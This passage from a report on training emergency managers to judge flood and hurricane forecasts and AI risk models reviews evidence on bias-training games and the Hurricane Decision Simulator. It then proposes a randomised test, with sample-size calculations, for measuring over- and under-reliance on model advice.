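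A second objection is that the game may only have made students more cautious. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but the effect of training remained after the researchers adjusted for confidence (p = 0.047). Their written reasons also contained fewer arguments for racing, 1.45 on average compared with 2.07. However, confidence in a decision isn't the same as willingness to take a risk. Withdrawing was the right answer for everyone, so a student who had learned to withdraw from every race would have had a perfect score, just as a player who never follows a model's advice can never be marked as over-relying on it. A second case in which racing was the right choice would have shown whether the students had only become more cautious.

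Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, make the broadest criticism. They found only 12 studies that measured the effects of bias training at least two weeks later, and only Sellier's tested transfer to a realistic task in a different setting. They conclude that there isn't enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions, and suspect that players learn a trick for one type of problem. Sellier's racing case counts against that suspicion because it looked nothing like the problems in the game, but one successful test on one case doesn't show how far the skill extends.

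Korteling and colleagues also seem to misread the result when they say that about 19% of the students showed transfer and call this a low number. The 19% is the relative fall in the share of students who raced. Nobody can tell from the data which students the game helped, and many of those who withdrew would have withdrawn anyway.

Other experiments suggest that the large falls in Morewedge's questionnaire scores overstate what the games achieved. His study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a similar test three times. Rhodes and colleagues, whose work Korteling and colleagues summarise, found that people who watched an unrelated video also became less biased over eight weeks, though by less than people who played the games. In their second experiment, no game beat the training video after 12 weeks. A meta-analysis by Tangen, Saeri and colleagues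 of randomised trials of bias training in education found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations relative to control groups. Sellier's result converts to about 0.33, which is similarly small.

Most of these participants were students, but people who assess risks for a living may benefit too. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained 71 analysts who had contributed to a European country's national risk assessment, along with 118 master's students. The training took about 40 minutes and consisted of a short lecture followed by the racing case as a group exercise. Confirmation bias fell by a similar amount in both groups, on questions about national risks and on general ones. However, the second test came the same day, and there was again no untrained group. Even after training, the analysts gave biased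 answers to at least 35% of the questions.

None of these games trained people to use an AI system or any other risk model. An officer who has learned to look for evidence against her first judgement may be more willing to accept a forecast that contradicts it, but she may also look harder for reasons to reject the forecast. We don't know which effect is stronger, so an agency can't assume that a bias game will improve its officers' use of a flood model.

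### The Hurricane Decision Simulator and 157 students

The Hurricane Decision Simulator trains people with forecasts, and its developers tested it on the engineering students mentioned at the start of this report. *Evaluating the Hurricane Decision Simulator*, by MacKenzie, Hetherington and colleagues, describes the experiment. On the first day, 157 students read about three storms and chose for each whether to evacuate, shelter in place or do neither yet. They then practised with the simulator for about 15 minutes. On the second day, they all worked through the same five simulated storms, the last three of which matched the written descriptions.

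Hetherington, Prisacari and MacKenzie (2017), in *Assessing the impacts of Simulation on Decision Making*, report that many students made different decisions in a simulator than when they read about a matched storm. For the first storm, most chose to evacuate when they read about it, but the most common choice in the simulator was to wait. For the other two, most chose to shelter when they read about the storm, but in the simulator most chose to wait, though many chose to evacuate. Students also rated their own decisions more highly in the later storms than in the first.

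The statistics are less impressive than they look. The researchers used 50% as the baseline for the share of students who changed their decision, and their p-values imply that roughly three-quarters did. But with three options, students choosing at random on both days would have changed their decision two-thirds of the time. A separate test showed that the second-day choices weren't random, at least in the first two storms, but it doesn't show that practice caused the changes.

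The shift towards waiting is also uncertain. The main comparison left out students who had already evacuated or sheltered in the simulated storm, so it covered only those who had waited up to that point. This removed nearly half the class in the first scenario. In a later analysis of all the students, those who had first chosen to shelter in that scenario were more likely to switch to evacuating than to waiting. The developers, Regnier and MacKenzie, also became more cautious, telling a conference in 2018 that the simulator "may slightly influence people to wait".

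Even a clear shift would not have shown that students decided better. Without a control group, it could have causes other than practice:

- The simulator asks again at the next forecast, so waiting may feel safer there than it does on paper.
- Everyone had just seen how the same two storms turned out. If those storms did little damage, students may have learned to wait for the wrong reason.
- Some students may simply have changed their minds on a second look.

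The researchers could have isolated the effect of practice by having a random half of the class skip it and go straight to the matched storms in the simulator.

The developers would also have needed a right answer for each storm, because waiting is the best choice in some storms and reckless in others. The students knew what an evacuation would cost, but not how much loss it would prevent. If the developers had set a figure for the prevented loss, they could have used replays, as in a debriefing, to find the option with the lowest average loss in each storm. They could then have checked whether students waited more in the storms where waiting was best and less in the others.

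### Limits of learning by simulation

*AI-Enabled Serious Games* (Tripathi and Kapralos, 2026) reports that more realistic graphics and equipment, which designers often add to make training work better, don't reliably improve learning and can distract people from what they are supposed to learn. But too little realism can hide problems. Nieuwborg and Wolbers cite a study of a full-scale exercise at 16 hospitals, which concluded that such exercises reveal communication and coordination failures that tabletop exercises tend to conceal. In training people to use a model, realism probably matters most in the information they use to judge the forecast, such as the time of issue, the gauge readings and the delay before an update.

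Players don't face real consequences in an exercise, even when the screens are realistic. An officer may readily order a simulated evacuation because she won't have to justify its cost to a mayor, or ignore a flood warning because nobody will drown. Organisers can add a little pressure by having her defend the decision to a senior official, but they can't tell from the game how she would act with lives at risk.

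Skills also fade. In Morewedge's first experiment, the game's effect on confirmation bias fell from 1.09 standard deviations immediately after play to 0.58 after eight weeks. An officer who trains in May might not face her first hurricane until September, but none of the 12 studies that Korteling and colleagues reviewed followed people for longer than 12 weeks. Playing twice may help, since three of the four studies that compared it with playing once found a larger reduction in bias. A short refresher before the season is a reasonable precaution, although the best timing is unknown.

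Players can also keep applying what they learned after the model has changed. Suppose a flood model gets half its forecasts wrong when debris blocks a bridge, and players learn to overrule it when this happens. If the developers then fix the fault and the error rate for blocked bridges falls to 5%, an officer who still overrules the model in those cases will be wrong 19 times in 20. Agencies should repeat the test after a major update, and teach players both the weaknesses in the game and how to look up a model's current ones.

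Cost matters because a cheaper method may work nearly as well. A game is expensive to build, but adding players costs little. If a game costs $200,000 and a training video $20,000, an agency with 200 officers pays $1,000 per officer for the game and $100 for the video. To justify the difference, the game has to produce $900 more benefit per officer than the video. In Rhodes's second experiment, the games had no advantage over the video after 12 weeks. An agency that shares the game with nine others of the same size would pay $100 per officer.

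Some developers hope that AI can make games cheaper and better by writing new scenarios and adapting the difficulty, feedback and hints to each player. Tripathi and Kapralos think this could solve real problems, since designers now spend many hours on each scenario and players can soon run out of new ones. But they note that few controlled studies have tested whether such features produce lasting, transferable skills. An adaptive system can also raise scores without teaching anything, for instance by repeating familiar problems or giving too many hints. If a flood game told players to check the forecast's age just before every planted error, their over-reliance rate would be very low even if they couldn't spot the errors unaided. The final test should therefore be given without hints.

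### A better test

An agency could combine the strengths of these studies. Suppose it wants to know whether a flood game reduces over-reliance without increasing under-reliance.

The agency would first assign officers at random to play the game or watch a video. Both should last the same time and teach the same checks, such as looking at when a forecast was issued, so that any difference in results comes from the game's practice and feedback. Without the video group, the agency might learn that training works but not whether it needed a game. If the agency also wants to know whether either method beats no training, it can add a third group that takes the test before being trained. The first two groups don't need a test before training, because random assignment makes the groups similar on average and an early test would show officers what the researchers are looking for.

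About eight weeks later, every officer would face a new task during an ordinary exercise. To test whether the training transfers, the task should use a different hazard and model, perhaps one that forecasts how a wildfire will spread. Some of the model's recommendations would rest on old wind data, which is the same type of fault as an old gauge reading but looks different on the screen. Others would be surprising but correct, to identify officers who have learned to reject anything odd.

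The officers shouldn't know that this exercise tests the earlier training. They can agree beforehand to take part in research during the year, and learn the details afterwards. The agency should never plant a false forecast in a live warning system.

Before the exercise, the researchers should decide which recommendations are right and publish their plan for analysing the results. Each officer records her judgement before seeing the model's recommendation, so that the researchers can report how often each group accepts wrong recommendations (over-reliance) and rejects right ones (under-reliance). A fall in over-reliance is an improvement only if it is clearly larger than any rise in under-reliance.

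### How many people it takes

Suppose officers who watched the video follow 30% of the wrong advice, and the agency hopes the game will bring this down to 20%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference if it exists (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of decisions needed in each group is:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.30 × 0.70) + (0.20 × 0.80)] ÷ (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290**

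The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The expression in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference to detect. Halving that difference would roughly quadruple the number of decisions needed.

Only decisions in which wrong advice contradicted the officer count towards the 290, and the formula assumes that they are independent. Five decisions by the same officer are not, because a trusting officer will tend to follow the model each time. If each officer makes m such decisions, and the correlation between decisions by the same person is ρ, the researchers have to multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, which is only an assumption here, the numbers are:

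| Relevant decisions per officer | Decisions needed per group | Officers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 5 | 522 | 105 |
| 10 | 812 | 82 |
| 20 | 1,392 | 70 |

Having each officer make more decisions at first reduces the number of officers needed, but at this correlation each group needs at least 58 officers, however many decisions each one makes. If officers decide in teams, the last column counts teams, so 105 teams of five would be 525 people.

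The agency needs a separate sample-size calculation for under-reliance. Suppose officers in both groups reject 40% of the correct advice that contradicts them, and the agency wants to rule out a rise of 10 percentage points or more. With a 2.5% risk of wrongly ruling it out, that takes about 376 independent decisions per group, or 136 officers making five each. Some officers will miss the delayed test. In the first experiment on the bias blind spot, only 73% of participants completed all the tests up to eight weeks. At that rate, the agency would have to start with 187 officers per group, or 374 in total, to end up with 136 per group.

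Few agencies have that many people to train. The Marines in New Orleans took about three years to put almost 200 people through their simulator. An agency with 30 officers per group, each making five relevant decisions, could reliably detect only a very large improvement, such as a fall in over-reliance from 30% to about 12%. If it finds no significant difference, the game may still have helped. Several agencies could run the same test and combine their results, provided each publishes how many times its officers followed and rejected right and wrong advice, even if the game did no better than the video.
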